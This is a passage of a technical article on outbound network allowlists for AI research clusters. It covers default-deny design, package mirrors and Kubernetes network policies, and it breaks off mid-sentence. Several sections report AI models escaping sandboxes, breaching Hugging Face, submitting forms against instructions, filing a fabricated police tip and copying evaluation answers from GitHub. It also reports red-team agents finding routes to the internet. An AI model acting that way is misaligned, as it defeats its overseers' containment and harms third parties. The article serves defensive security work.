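# Outbound Network Allowlists for AI Research Clusters, and How to Keep Them Short

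## What an outbound allowlist protects on a research cluster

An outbound network allowlist is a list of the outside destinations that machines on a private network may contact. The network blocks all other outbound connections. AI laboratories keep these lists on their research clusters, the groups of connected machines where researchers run training, evaluation and analysis jobs, mainly because those machines hold model weights.

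Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI, the laboratory that makes ChatGPT, describes them as "stored in a file or series of files" (quoted in The Decoder), so a thief who copies those files has the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, contrasts the months of engineering and millions of dollars spent on training with the negligible cost to a competitor of running the stolen model.

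### One training job, from submission to first download

Suppose a researcher wants to train a small model overnight. She writes a short file naming the program to run, the number of graphics processors it needs, and a container image, which bundles the program with the software it depends on. She submits the file to Kubernetes, the usual scheduler on such clusters, which finds machines with free processors and starts the job there as one or more pods. A pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, and consists of one or more containers that share a network address. Pods make the job's network connections, and most of the rules operators write apply to pods.

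The machine may download a pod's container image before the pod's program starts. It does this over its own connection, so a rule about the pod does not cover the download. Operators who want to control the download have to restrict the machine as well, or keep the images inside the cluster.

The program starts but lacks a Python package, so it tries to download it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, at pypi.org. Networks deliver data to numeric addresses, so the pod first sends that domain name to a resolver, a server that looks up the matching address through the Domain Name System (DNS). Clusters usually run their own resolver, which forwards names it doesn't recognise to another resolver outside the cluster.

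Once the pod has the address, it opens an encrypted web connection. The server presents a certificate to prove that it controls the name, and the two ends agree on keys. From then on, equipment between them can see the address, the timing, the amount of data and usually the name of the site, but not which file the pod requests or what it sends. The index returns a link to the package under a different name, files.pythonhosted.org, so the pod repeats the name lookup and certificate check. A single install command therefore needs two entries on the allowlist.

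A download begins with an outgoing request, so the pod has also sent data before receiving any. The pod that now runs a stranger's package may be the one that holds the model in memory and saves copies of the weights during training.

### Why defenders guard the way out

No defender can list every way into a cluster, which might include a stolen password, a flaw in a forgotten service, a malicious package or an employee. But a thief who wants the weights must get them out, and a cluster can have far fewer ways out than weaknesses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Such a limit works even when nobody notices the attempt, which is why the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting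 models against the most capable attackers, calls for building it into hardware.

That argument is about volume, but an allowlist restricts only destinations. It stops a theft only if the thief cannot collect the data from any permitted host, so even a short list fails if it includes a general file-sharing service. Laboratories therefore combine allowlists with limits on volume. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its protections included controls on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the cluster.

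An allowlist on the cluster also covers only the cluster's own outgoing connections. If the storage that holds the weights accepts connections from the internet, a thief with the right credentials can read them from elsewhere without touching the cluster. Employees can carry out drives. Finished models also leave research clusters legitimately, to run on the machines that serve customers. *CloakLM* argues that those machines are more exposed, because they include rented processors in shared data centres, while training tends to run on uniform clusters under tighter control. OpenAI, however, describes its research infrastructure as hard to secure because the work on it is so varied and changes so fast. Both descriptions can be true, since one large training run is uniform, while the several hundred experiments around it are varied and need unusual downloads.

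### Who or what sends the unwanted traffic

**An insider** may be a dishonest employee or an outsider using an employee's stolen account. Either one has legitimate access to something, can learn what is on the allowlist, and may be entitled to request additions. A short list still helps, but much also depends on who approves new entries and whether permitted services accept accounts that the laboratory does not own. Unlike with software, security staff can ask the person to explain their actions.

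**A compromised software package.** An attacker tampers with a package that thousands of organisations install, and the tampered code runs inside each of them with whatever rights the job has. Laboratories already face this threat. By May 2026, OpenAI had published a response to an attack on the TanStack packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The allowlist doesn't keep such code out, because it arrives through an entry that the operators approved, but the list can stop the code from reporting back. An attacker who targets so many organisations usually doesn't know what any one cluster permits, and if the code tries to contact the attacker's own server, default deny blocks it. The protection weakens as a cluster's list fills up with services that everybody else permits too.

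Research jobs increasingly let models write and run programs, and a model may try to reach the internet simply because its task seems to require it. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, and breached Hugging Face, a third-party platform for sharing AI models. A review of each allowlist entry therefore has to consider what a persistent program could do to the host at the other end, as well as whether weights could leave through it.

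Models are also more persistent than employees. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that cybersecurity evaluations reward models for probing their surroundings and working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. A weakness that an employee would never find may turn up in one of those runs. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the models did not have to break through a boundary, because a third-party test environment had accidentally been left with internet access. Anthropic then reviewed recent internal evaluations that had run inside its own sandbox tooling and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside resources. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside. On that evidence, an operator should worry at least as much about a missing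 rule as about one that a model defeats.

One boundary has to hold against all of these. Anthropic's engineers argue that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be taken out of it, whether by a user, an inventive model or an attacker. Likewise, if no job can reach a destination, no job can send data there, whatever the cause.

### Default deny, and three questions inside one entry

Default deny means the network blocks any connection not expressly permitted. A blocklist, which permits everything except known bad destinations, works poorly here because a thief can set up a new server in minutes. Default deny blocks connections to that server even if the defenders don't know it exists.

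The rule does not guarantee that the exceptions are good ones. For example, a data team might request an entry for a public code-hosting site so that one nightly job can download one repository, with no need to upload anything. The network can end up permitting much more than that, and it helps to separate three questions that operators tend to combine in a single allowlist entry.

1. **Which job may connect?** If the entry applies to the whole cluster, every pod gains access to the site, including the pods that hold unreleased weights and have no use for it. An entry tied to the nightly job would expose only what that job can read.
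2. **To which host?** A list of names handles this best, yet a host is a coarse unit. One name on a hosting site covers the repositories of millions of strangers, and the entry cannot distinguish the laboratory's account from theirs.
3. **To send or to receive?** Here an ordinary entry gives almost no control. Network rules govern who may open a connection, and once it is open, data flows both ways. "Downloads only" describes what the team intended. To enforce it, some component has to read the requests themselves, which the encryption hides from anything in the middle.

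Sending data can do harm even when no secret leaks. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a model that submitted an online form after being told to stop before submission, and another run that sent a police tip form filled with invented information. The site that served the form also accepted the submission, so an allowlist of hosts would have allowed or blocked reading and submitting together.

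The length of an allowlist is a poor first measure of how much it exposes. Twenty entries, each tied to one job and open only for downloads, may expose less than three that apply across the cluster and accept uploads. Length still matters, because a reviewer can read a short list in full.

### What laboratories say they do

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, June 2024) describes research clusters that ran Kubernetes on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default, with authorised outside destinations on an explicit allowlist. To "keep this allowlist short", OpenAI said it used private network links to cloud services wherever the provider offered them. A private link lets a job reach a service without crossing the public internet, so the service needs no allowlist entry. The storage that held research weights was also behind private links,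 which helps protect against a thief trying to read it over the public internet.

OpenAI used other controls alongside its network rules. More than one person had to approve access to storage containing weights, and that access expired unless someone renewed it. The company did not say whether allowlist entries also expired. It said that research sometimes makes exceptions vital and that these come with compensating controls, but it did not say how many exceptions there were. The threats it named were theft, compromise and misuse of employee accounts, and did not include code written by a model.

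That omission shows the document's age. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stronger requirements. The company had first paused every run on its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It now required stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-generated or other untrusted code, and for software that a model's output could compromise. It also isolated riskier jobs from the internet, with controls designed so that compromising one job or supporting service "does not, by itself" open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not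 a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, though the incident had shown the urgency.

The requirement about a single compromise is more demanding than the 2024 policy. A cluster can have default deny and a very short allowlist and still fail this requirement. If one server makes all outside connections for the jobs and can itself reach the whole internet, one flaw in that server is enough to bypass the allowlist. To pass, the operators need a second, independent barrier, such as a firewall beyond the server that enforces the same list.

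It is less clear how far OpenAI had got. It wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" the requirements, that the strictest level applied to cyber-related work and to Astra, its most capable model at the time, and that a significant number of workloads remained paused until they met the new requirements. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that the network boundaries had already been reconfigured so that a single compromise could not give access, but this presents a design aim as a result. About a month later, on 20 September, a model in training got out through a misconfiguration in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI paused frontier training again. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reported in October that the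 company had decided to keep live internet access out of frontier training altogether. Outsiders cannot tell whether the August controls already covered the September training run.

Anthropic's August 2026 post covers this in one line, listing "Setting our computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default" among the results of a security effort that began in early April. Anthropic said most of this work came before the July incidents. The wording suggests that some of its clusters did not block outbound traffic by default until 2026, two years after OpenAI said it did so. Anthropic did not say what exceptions it permits or who grants them.

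### How little of this outsiders can check

All of these statements come from the companies that run the clusters. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* called the 2024 description a rare glimpse, but both that article and SecurityWeek's two years later restate what OpenAI published, so neither is independent confirmation. OpenAI said that a leading consultancy had tried to break into its research environment, but it did not name the firm or report its findings, and it deliberately withheld the details of its detection systems. Anthropic plans a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, but the review will cover incidents in other people's test environments and will not audit Anthropic's clusters.

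Outsiders can examine a product's network rules more easily than a research cluster's. In January 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer, tested the container that ChatGPT gives its users for running code. He found that programs there could not make outside requests directly, but the package installers pip and npm worked through internal proxies. Anyone with an account could repeat the test. Nobody outside a laboratory can submit a job to its research cluster, so the public learns about the network rules there mostly when they fail and the company chooses to disclose it. Even the companies can be slow to notice a failure. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its July incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incidents.

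Laboratories have a fair reason to keep their allowlists secret, because a published list would show a thief which services to target. They could still publish, without naming any hosts, how many entries the list has, how many accept uploads, how many apply to every job, and when an outside tester last tried to get data out of the cluster.

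## What research jobs need, and what can be served from inside

The first step in shortening an allowlist is to find out which outside services the jobs use. Researchers are a poor source for this, because most of the connections come from tools they didn't write. The researcher with the overnight job knew she needed a Python package, but she may not have known that installing it requires two host names on the allowlist, or that the machine running her pod makes its own connections.

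### Taking the inventory

The usual method is to write the default-deny rules and run them for a while in log-only mode, which records each connection the rules would have blocked but lets it through. Kubernetes' own network policies have no such mode, though some of the network plugins that enforce them add one. Without such a plugin, an operator can build much the same record from two logs. The resolver's log shows which pod looked up which name. A flow log, which the cluster's network layer can keep, shows which pod then connected to which address and how many bytes went each way. Matching the two by pod and time gives a list of names, each with its owner and traffic volume.

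A month is a sensible observation period. Two weeks would catch the nightly jobs but could miss a monthly evaluation or a licence that renews on the first of the month. Some connections, such as a crash reporter's, happen only when something breaks, and no observation period will catch them all. The operator should expect some jobs to fail when enforcement starts and have somebody ready to deal with them.

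Log-only mode leaves the cluster open while it runs, which is a large risk if the machines hold unreleased weights. Operators can instead enforce default deny from the start, one team at a time, and read the log of refused connections. Some jobs will fail, but this avoids a month of exposure.

Turning the log directly into the allowlist is a mistake, because the log records the connections jobs made, whether or not they were needed. If a tampered package was already contacting an attacker's server during that month, a list generated from the log would permanently allow that server.

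A raw log may contain several hundred names, so the next step is to group them by purpose, which can help identify what could replace each outside service. Most traffic on a research cluster falls into eight groups: software packages, container images, source code, models, datasets, experiment logs, licences for commercial software, and the clock and login services that every machine depends on.

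- Packages, images, code, public models and public datasets are files. A given version doesn't change after its publisher releases it, so one internal copy can serve every job.
- Experiment logs travel outwards. Jobs send loss curves, settings and sometimes saved model files to a service that draws the charts. No copy can replace that service, so the laboratory has to run the receiving server itself.
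- Licence, clock and login services return small answers that have to be current. An internal server can usually give them.

Traffic that fits no heading is worth asking the job's owner about. Sometimes a library is sending usage statistics by default, and one setting turns them off.

For each service, the operator also records whether jobs use it at build time, when a build machine assembles the container image, or at run time, when the job has its GPUs and often the model weights. Moving a download from run time to build time takes it off the research cluster's allowlist, and the researcher still gets the same software. The build machines keep their outside connection, but they hold no weights that could be stolen.

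Baseten, which hosts models for its customers, documents the same choice. If a customer's model downloads weights or installs packages at startup, the customer has to add the hosts that serve them to the allowlist, but weights cached at build time need no entry. For one class of model, Baseten's deployment tool also warns the user when a required host is missing. A laboratory could add a similar check to job submission, so that researchers learn about a missing entry before waiting half a day for processors.

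When all packages are built into the image in advance, changing one means rebuilding an image that may run to many gigabytes, which will frustrate a researcher who wants to try five versions in an afternoon. Most research clusters therefore still need some package service that works at run time.

### One fine-tuning job, line by line

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new data. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on a public dataset, using a training library that a colleague has modified. The table shows the outside connections that a month of logging might record for this job.

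| Outside destination | Purpose | When the job uses it | Internal substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub (registry-1.docker.io, auth.docker.io) | Base container image | Before the start; the machine downloads it, not the pod | Internal container registry |
| PyPI (pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org) | Python packages | Build time, and run time if the script installs anything at startup | Package mirror |
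| GitHub (github.com) | The modified training library | Build time | Internal code server, fixed to one version |
| Hugging Face (huggingface.co) | The open model and the public dataset | Once, before the first run | Internal store for models and datasets |
| Weights & Biases (api.wandb.ai) | Hosted experiment log | Throughout the run | Logging server that the laboratory runs |
| Software vendor's licence server | Permission to run a commercial profiler | At the start, then at intervals | Licence server inside the cluster |
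| Public time servers (pool.ntp.org) | Correct clock | Throughout; the machine uses it, not the pod | Internal time server |
| Hosted login provider | Short-lived credentials for storage | At the start, then every hour or so | Internal service that issues credentials |

One ordinary job uses at least ten host names. Docker Hub, GitHub and Hugging Face add to that number because they send large files from other hosts, which they change from time to time.

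The Hugging Face row shows why the log needs interpreting. The job needs the model once, but the log may show a connection on every run, because Hugging Face's library by default checks for a newer version whenever it loads a model. An offline setting stops the check. Without an internal copy, the job can also waste a lot of bandwidth. The model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so if 64 pods each download it, about a terabyte comes into the cluster per run.

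The experiment log is the only row where the job needs to send data out, and the hosted service accepts data for any customer's account, not just the laboratory's. GitHub and Hugging Face also accept uploads, although this job only needs to download from them. These three rows are therefore the most valuable to replace.

Once the operator has put all the substitutes in place, the job needs no allowlist entry for an outside host. The registry, the package mirror and the model store still need outside connections to get their files, but a few servers with fixed functions make those connections instead of every pod on the cluster. Those servers do not need to hold the laboratory's own weights or run a researcher's code.

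Login is often the hardest service to bring inside. Many companies rent their login system from an outside provider, and an internal service that issues credentials to jobs may still have to check with that provider.

### What happens when a job asks a mirror for a package

A mirror is an internal copy of an outside service. A Python package mirror behaves like PyPI, so researchers type the same install command as usual. The installer sends its request to the mirror's address, which the operator has set in the container image.

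1. The mirror receives the request, looks in its own storage and finds no copy.
2. It downloads the file from PyPI. It then computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and compares it with the hash that PyPI publishes. If they differ, it discards the file.
3. It scans the file against lists of known malicious packages and known security flaws. Some operators also refuse any version less than a few days old, because outsiders often catch a malicious release of a popular package within that time.
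4. It stores the file with its hash, the date and the name of the job that asked for it.
5. It sends the file to the job.

When a second job requests the same package version, the mirror serves it from storage without connecting to the outside, so the job still runs if PyPI is down.

Scanning finds what somebody has already reported, so it does little against a new attack on a small package. The hash check protects the job even if someone has tampered with the mirror. A careful project keeps a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package it uses, and the job's installer refuses any file that doesn't match. A match shows that the file is the same one the project used before, but not that it is harmless.

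The mirror also has to handle the laboratory's own packages. If a job requests an internal package and the mirror also searches PyPI for the name, an outsider who has registered that name there can supply the code. Operators avoid this by reserving internal names, so the mirror never searches for them outside.

Mirrors for other kinds of file work in the same way. Container images have hashes, and code repositories identify each saved state by one.

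### A cache that fetches on demand, or a copy that somebody fills

The mirror in that example is an on-demand cache, which starts empty and fills as jobs make requests. The alternative is a curated copy, which a scheduled import job fills from an approved list. The curated copy refuses requests for anything else.

The cache offers each package as soon as PyPI has it, unless the operator has set a minimum age, and it needs little work after the initial setup. Its weakness is that any job can make it fetch a package. If a job requests a misspelt name, the cache fetches whatever a stranger has published under that misspelling, unless the scan flags it. Jobs can also use the cache to send data out, because a job can request any name, and the cache sends an outside server the name of each package it is missing. That channel is narrow, but any program running on the cluster can use it.

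A curated copy closes that channel, since the import job works from its own list, but its packages are only as recent as the last import. With a weekly import, a fix for a serious flaw can arrive seven days late unless somebody runs the import by hand. A curated copy also takes more labour, because a single machine-learning library can depend on dozens of other packages, each with its own release schedule, and somebody has to approve them all or write a rule that does. If approval takes three days, a researcher under pressure may copy the package from her laptop through shared storage, where it won't be scanned.

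An on-demand cache with a minimum age suits build machines and clusters that hold only public models. A curated copy is worth the extra work where jobs can read unreleased weights, provided that someone answers requests for additions within hours.

### How health researchers handle packages

Hospitals and universities faced a similar problem with patient records before AI laboratories faced it with model weights. They built trusted research environments, which are closed sets of machines where approved researchers analyse sensitive data and a reviewer checks everything before it leaves. Those researchers also want software packages, but their machines have no open internet connection to fetch them.

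The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, has published the design of its environment, the Data Safe Haven, which sorts projects into tiers by the sensitivity of their data. In Tier 2, researchers can install anything from PyPI or from CRAN, the main registry for R, but only through a service inside the environment. In Tier 3, where the data are more sensitive, that service offers only packages approved in advance.

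The package rule depends on which data a project can read. An AI laboratory could apply the same rule by giving a broad package mirror to jobs that work on public models and a curated one to jobs that can open unreleased weights.

The comparison with health projects is limited because they tend to use a fairly stable set of statistical tools, while the software on a research cluster changes all the time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes a September post in which an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote that training draws on many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. The health rules were also designed for human users who might be careless or tempted, not for a program that spends days looking for flaws in the mirror.

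### A mirror with its own connection is part of the boundary

If a mirror can reach the internet and jobs can reach the mirror, only the mirror's software keeps the jobs from reaching the internet through it. The jobs' allowlist does not show this. According to Baseten's documentation, for example, if a customer enables the proxy that the company runs to deliver model files, requests through it can reach any destination the proxy serves, whatever the customer's allowlist permits.

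Before July 2026, OpenAI ran model-written code in a separate container for each run. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, those containers were meant to use internal package mirrors instead of public registries, to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable. Some workloads could also read web pages through a central cache. In July 2026, OpenAI agents still reached the internet through a permitted package service.

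OpenAI concluded that removing direct internet access is not enough if a job can still reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that themselves lead outside. This qualifies the company's 2024 advice, which presented private links as a way to keep the allowlist short. They do shorten it, but if the service at the far end of a link has its own internet connection, the link is a way out that the allowlist doesn't show.

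An operator can reduce this risk by splitting the mirror into two machines. One, the fetcher, downloads files from the internet and puts the finished files in shared storage. The other, the server, reads them from that storage and gives them to jobs, and it has no route to the internet. Jobs can connect to the server but not to the fetcher, so someone who takes over the server gains a machine with no internet connection.

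The split makes fetching on demand harder, because the server can't fetch a missing file itself. Instead, it can put the package's name and version in a queue for the fetcher, and the job tries again a few minutes later. Since jobs control what goes into the queue, the fetcher should check each name against a stored copy of the public index and refuse any that isn't there.

Jobs should also have read-only access to the package server. Package servers commonly accept uploads because software teams use them to publish their own work, so the operator has to turn uploads off for jobs. A separate build system can publish internal packages with its own credentials. The same caution applies to any directory, cache or log that one job can write to and another can read. Jobs that the operator meant to keep apart can use it to exchange files and messages, so a problem in one job can spread to others.

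OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that risky jobs can reach, and it has put firewalls behind the network gateways to enforce the same limits independently. It also wants to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network rules. High-risk jobs may use only a cached internet service, and only for specific workflows. Other research jobs may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the use. OpenAI also reported in its August 2026 post that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

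Outside critics stressed removing access. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the tested agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI said that some workloads needed browsing or packages, and that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Keirstead has the better argument for an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, because the operator can usually work out the necessary tools beforehand and put them in the image. His argument is weaker for open-ended research, where nobody knows days ahead which packages a job will need.

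### OpenAI takes frontier training offline

OpenAI went further in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, which describes an "offline world" for training its most capable models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents in training still get browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but these work on a stored and indexed collection of web material with no connection to the live internet. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. The company considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions.

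Press reports differ on the order of events. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* presents the policy as a response to weaknesses that OpenAI found in its own tests. But according to OpenAI's announcement on X, which ETV Bharat reproduced, the offline world already existed on 20 September, when a model escaped from it through a misconfiguration in name resolution. If OpenAI's order is right, taking the web content offline did not by itself disconnect the cluster. OpenAI strengthened the containment and restarted frontier training on 1 October.

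Business Standard reports that after the July breach, OpenAI reduced the routes by which models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. These routes serve much the same needs as the experiment-log and login rows in the fine-tuning table, which an internal copy of some files can't meet. OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the environment. They found flaws in nearly all the services it had kept, which let them reach the internet in limited ways. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors.

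The company's summary on X was more reassuring, reporting that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity". Both statements can be true, but the second relies on monitoring as well as network barriers. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported OpenAI's claim that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past the security controls, and its admission that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. According to Kitson, OpenAI also considered complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

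OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes network and cloud perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". This is hard to reconcile with the October account unless the remaining services now sit outside the perimeter or OpenAI has since replaced them with internal ones. An outsider can't tell which. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the design, because the first arrangement still leaves a connection to guard.

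Few organisations could copy the testing. Kitson put it at hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, and OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue it. Other organisations still benefit, because OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and to several open-source tools that isolate containers.

OpenAI plans to stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", as Engadget quotes it, but it did not describe those safeguards.

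Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers evaluations. The Tribune reported in October that Anthropic had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, and had moved some public evaluations offline or dropped them. For training, Anthropic was instead reportedly removing or fixing environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. It also updated its web-access tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. The new checks blocked all the cases it had already found, but this was a weak test because Anthropic knew those cases in advance.

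### Disconnection by default, or a short list

In an open letter of October 2026, which is not legally binding, scientists asked anyone who develops, runs or tests models capable of cyberattacks to start from a similar position and disconnect them from the internet by default. InfoCom counted 499 signatures, including those of the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Where a model stays connected, the signatories want its permissions to reflect how hard its behaviour is to predict. They also call for an international body to set containment standards and collect reports of failures, which would later become public.

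Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had already argued to Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at them. He doubted that a company doing this alone would gain enough security to justify the burden. His objection applies to a strict air gap, where no cable leads out. OpenAI's perimeters block traffic between the cluster and the internet, but this need not stop staff from working over a private company network. Private network access is much cheaper than moving staff to the data centres, but less secure, because an attacker who controls an employee's laptop may be able to use the same network.

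Disconnection helps most against a capable model, which can spend days testing every service within reach. InfoCom reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test sandbox and copied the answers to its evaluation from GitHub. Disconnection adds little against a compromised package, which default deny usually stops already, or against a dishonest employee, who can still use whatever route staff have for moving files.

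This supports the letter's limited scope. The signatories ask for disconnection where models can find and exploit software flaws, which would normally exclude the fine-tuning job in the table. For such a job, internal mirrors and a short allowlist give most of the protection of disconnection with much less inconvenience to the researcher. Jobs that run code written by a cyber-capable model should have no outside entries on their allowlists. They also should not share a mirror, a logging server or a login service with connected jobs, because any of these could give them a path to the internet.

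When a laboratory disconnects its jobs from the internet, somebody still has to select the stored pages, replace old ones and respond when a task needs a page that isn't there. Mistakes in the store matter less than mistakes in an allowlist, because they give a model an outdated page, whereas an allowlist mistake can give it access to a live server. The laboratory should still list every service its jobs can reach that has its own outside connection, and review that list as strictly as an allowlist.

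## Default-deny rules inside Kubernetes

Once most services have an internal copy, the operator has to limit jobs to those copies. On Kubernetes the usual tool is a network policy, a rule that lists the connections a set of pods may open or receive. In 2024, OpenAI described using network policies for this on its research clusters. Policy files are short, and most mistakes come from how Kubernetes combines them or from work it leaves to other software.

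### How policies select pods and add up

A network policy belongs to a namespace, a named section of the cluster that often holds one team's jobs. It selects pods there by their labels, short tags such as `team: evals` set in the job's file.

According to the official Kubernetes documentation, *Network Policies*, a pod may connect anywhere until a policy that covers egress selects it. After that, the pod may open only the connections that some policy permits. If several policies select the same pod, their permissions add up regardless of order, so a pod covered by one policy for the package mirror and another for the logging server can reach both.

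Standard network policies can only permit traffic. An operator can't write "everything except the file-sharing site", and no policy can withdraw what another one grants. A single careless policy that permits all destinations therefore undoes default deny for every pod it selects, even though the default-deny policy remains unchanged. To see what a pod can reach, a reviewer has to combine every policy that selects it.

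Kubernetes stores network policies but relies on the network plugin, the software that gives pods their addresses and carries their traffic, to enforce them. Some plugins don't enforce them, and Kubernetes still accepts the policies without an error. An operator with one of these plugins has a full set of rules and an open network, and will find out only by starting a pod and trying a connection that the rules should block.

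### An example that permits two destinations

The two policies below apply to a namespace called `research`. Together they block all egress except to the cluster's resolver and an egress proxy, a server that makes outside connections for jobs.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-egress
  namespace: research
spec:
  podSelector: {}        # empty: selects every pod in the namespace
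  policyTypes:
  - Egress               # no egress rules follow, so it permits nothing
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-resolver-and-proxy
  namespace: research
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:                  # the cluster's resolver
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
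      podSelector:       # no dash here: both conditions must hold
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
  - to:                  # the egress proxy
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: egress-proxy
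    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 3128
```

Without the resolver rule, pods could not look up any name, and almost every job would fail. Many people miss this the first time they apply default deny. A real cluster would need further rules of the same form for the package mirror, the model store and the storage that jobs read from.

Two small mistakes would change the meaning of the file. A dash in front of the first `podSelector` would make Kubernetes read two separate permissions instead of one with two conditions. Jobs could then connect to every pod in `kube-system`, where the cluster's own services run. If the `policyTypes` lines were missing from the first policy, Kubernetes would treat it as a rule about incoming connections, because it contains no egress rules. It would then block connections into every pod. Only the second policy would still restrict outgoing traffic, so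 deleting it later would leave that traffic open. `kubectl describe` shows how Kubernetes has interpreted a policy, which is a quick way to catch both mistakes.

If a policy restricts incoming connections to the proxy's pods, it must allow those from `research`, because a connection between two pods works only if both ends permit it.

### Traffic that a correct policy still misses

Even on a plugin that enforces the whole standard, network policies do not cover all traffic. A pod can always exchange traffic with the machine it runs on, so the job can reach any service listening on that machine. If that service has its own internet connection, the operator should put it on the same list as the mirrors and caches. Policies also cover only TCP, UDP and SCTP. For other protocols, such as ICMP, which `ping` uses, the behaviour depends on the plugin.

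A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run without protection until processing finishes, and the Kubernetes API doesn't show when that is. Creating the default-deny policy together with the namespace, before anyone can submit a job to it, avoids this gap. The plugin then isolates new pods as soon as they start, but the rules that allow connections may take effect a few seconds later, so jobs should retry connections that fail at startup.

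When a policy change forbids a connection that is already open, the connection may stay open, because Kubernetes does not require network plugins to cut it. A training run can last for weeks, so a connection opened on the first day may remain after the entry that permitted it is removed. An operator who removes an entry for security reasons should restart the jobs that were using it.

### Why an address rule failed in April 2026

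The standard Kubernetes network policy identifies destinations outside the cluster only by IP address range. Every packet carries its destination address but few carry a domain name, so a packet filter can check addresses quickly without parsing anything else.

This suits a destination with a few fixed addresses of its own. Many large sites don't have these because they use a content delivery network, a company that answers requests for them from its own servers around the world. The addresses it gives out for a site change over time and differ by location, and many customers share them.

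In April 2026, a small team running AI agents on Kubernetes first planned its outbound rules around the wrong network plugin. Its published notes, rig-research's *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* (2026), compared seven designs on the assumption that the agents ran on Google's hosted Kubernetes. They actually ran on a lightweight distribution on one rented machine, where the Google-specific options did not exist, so the team retracted the plan. It kept the simplest option, a default-deny policy with permitted address ranges for GitHub and for Anthropic, whose models the agents used.

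According to rig-research's *Pitfall*, the team put that policy into service on 22 April and reverted it the same day. The policy permitted a block of 2,048 addresses that Anthropic publishes. But when a pod looked up `api.anthropic.com`, it received an address outside that block, belonging to the content delivery network Cloudflare. Every call to Anthropic failed, although the policy was valid.

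The team made this diagnosis itself, and one detail doesn't quite fit. Its earlier plan noted that Anthropic publishes a separate, smaller range for incoming connections, and that range falls inside the block the team had permitted. Whatever the full explanation, the team would have seen the mismatch if it had looked up the name from inside a pod before writing the rule.

The failure was at least safe, because it blocked too much. Allowing Cloudflare's addresses would have restored the calls, but it would also have let the cluster reach any other site that Cloudflare serves from them. rig-research instead recommended letting agents reach only a proxy inside the cluster, and letting only that proxy call Anthropic. The example policy above works the same way. The pods' rules then contain no outside addresses, so they don't need updating when those addresses change.

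### How Cilium turns a name into permitted addresses

Several plugins let an operator write a domain name in a rule. Cilium, an open-source plugin, is the most widely documented. Suppose the profiler in the fine-tuning job still needs its vendor's licence server, at `licence.example.com`. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* describes a mechanism that works like this:

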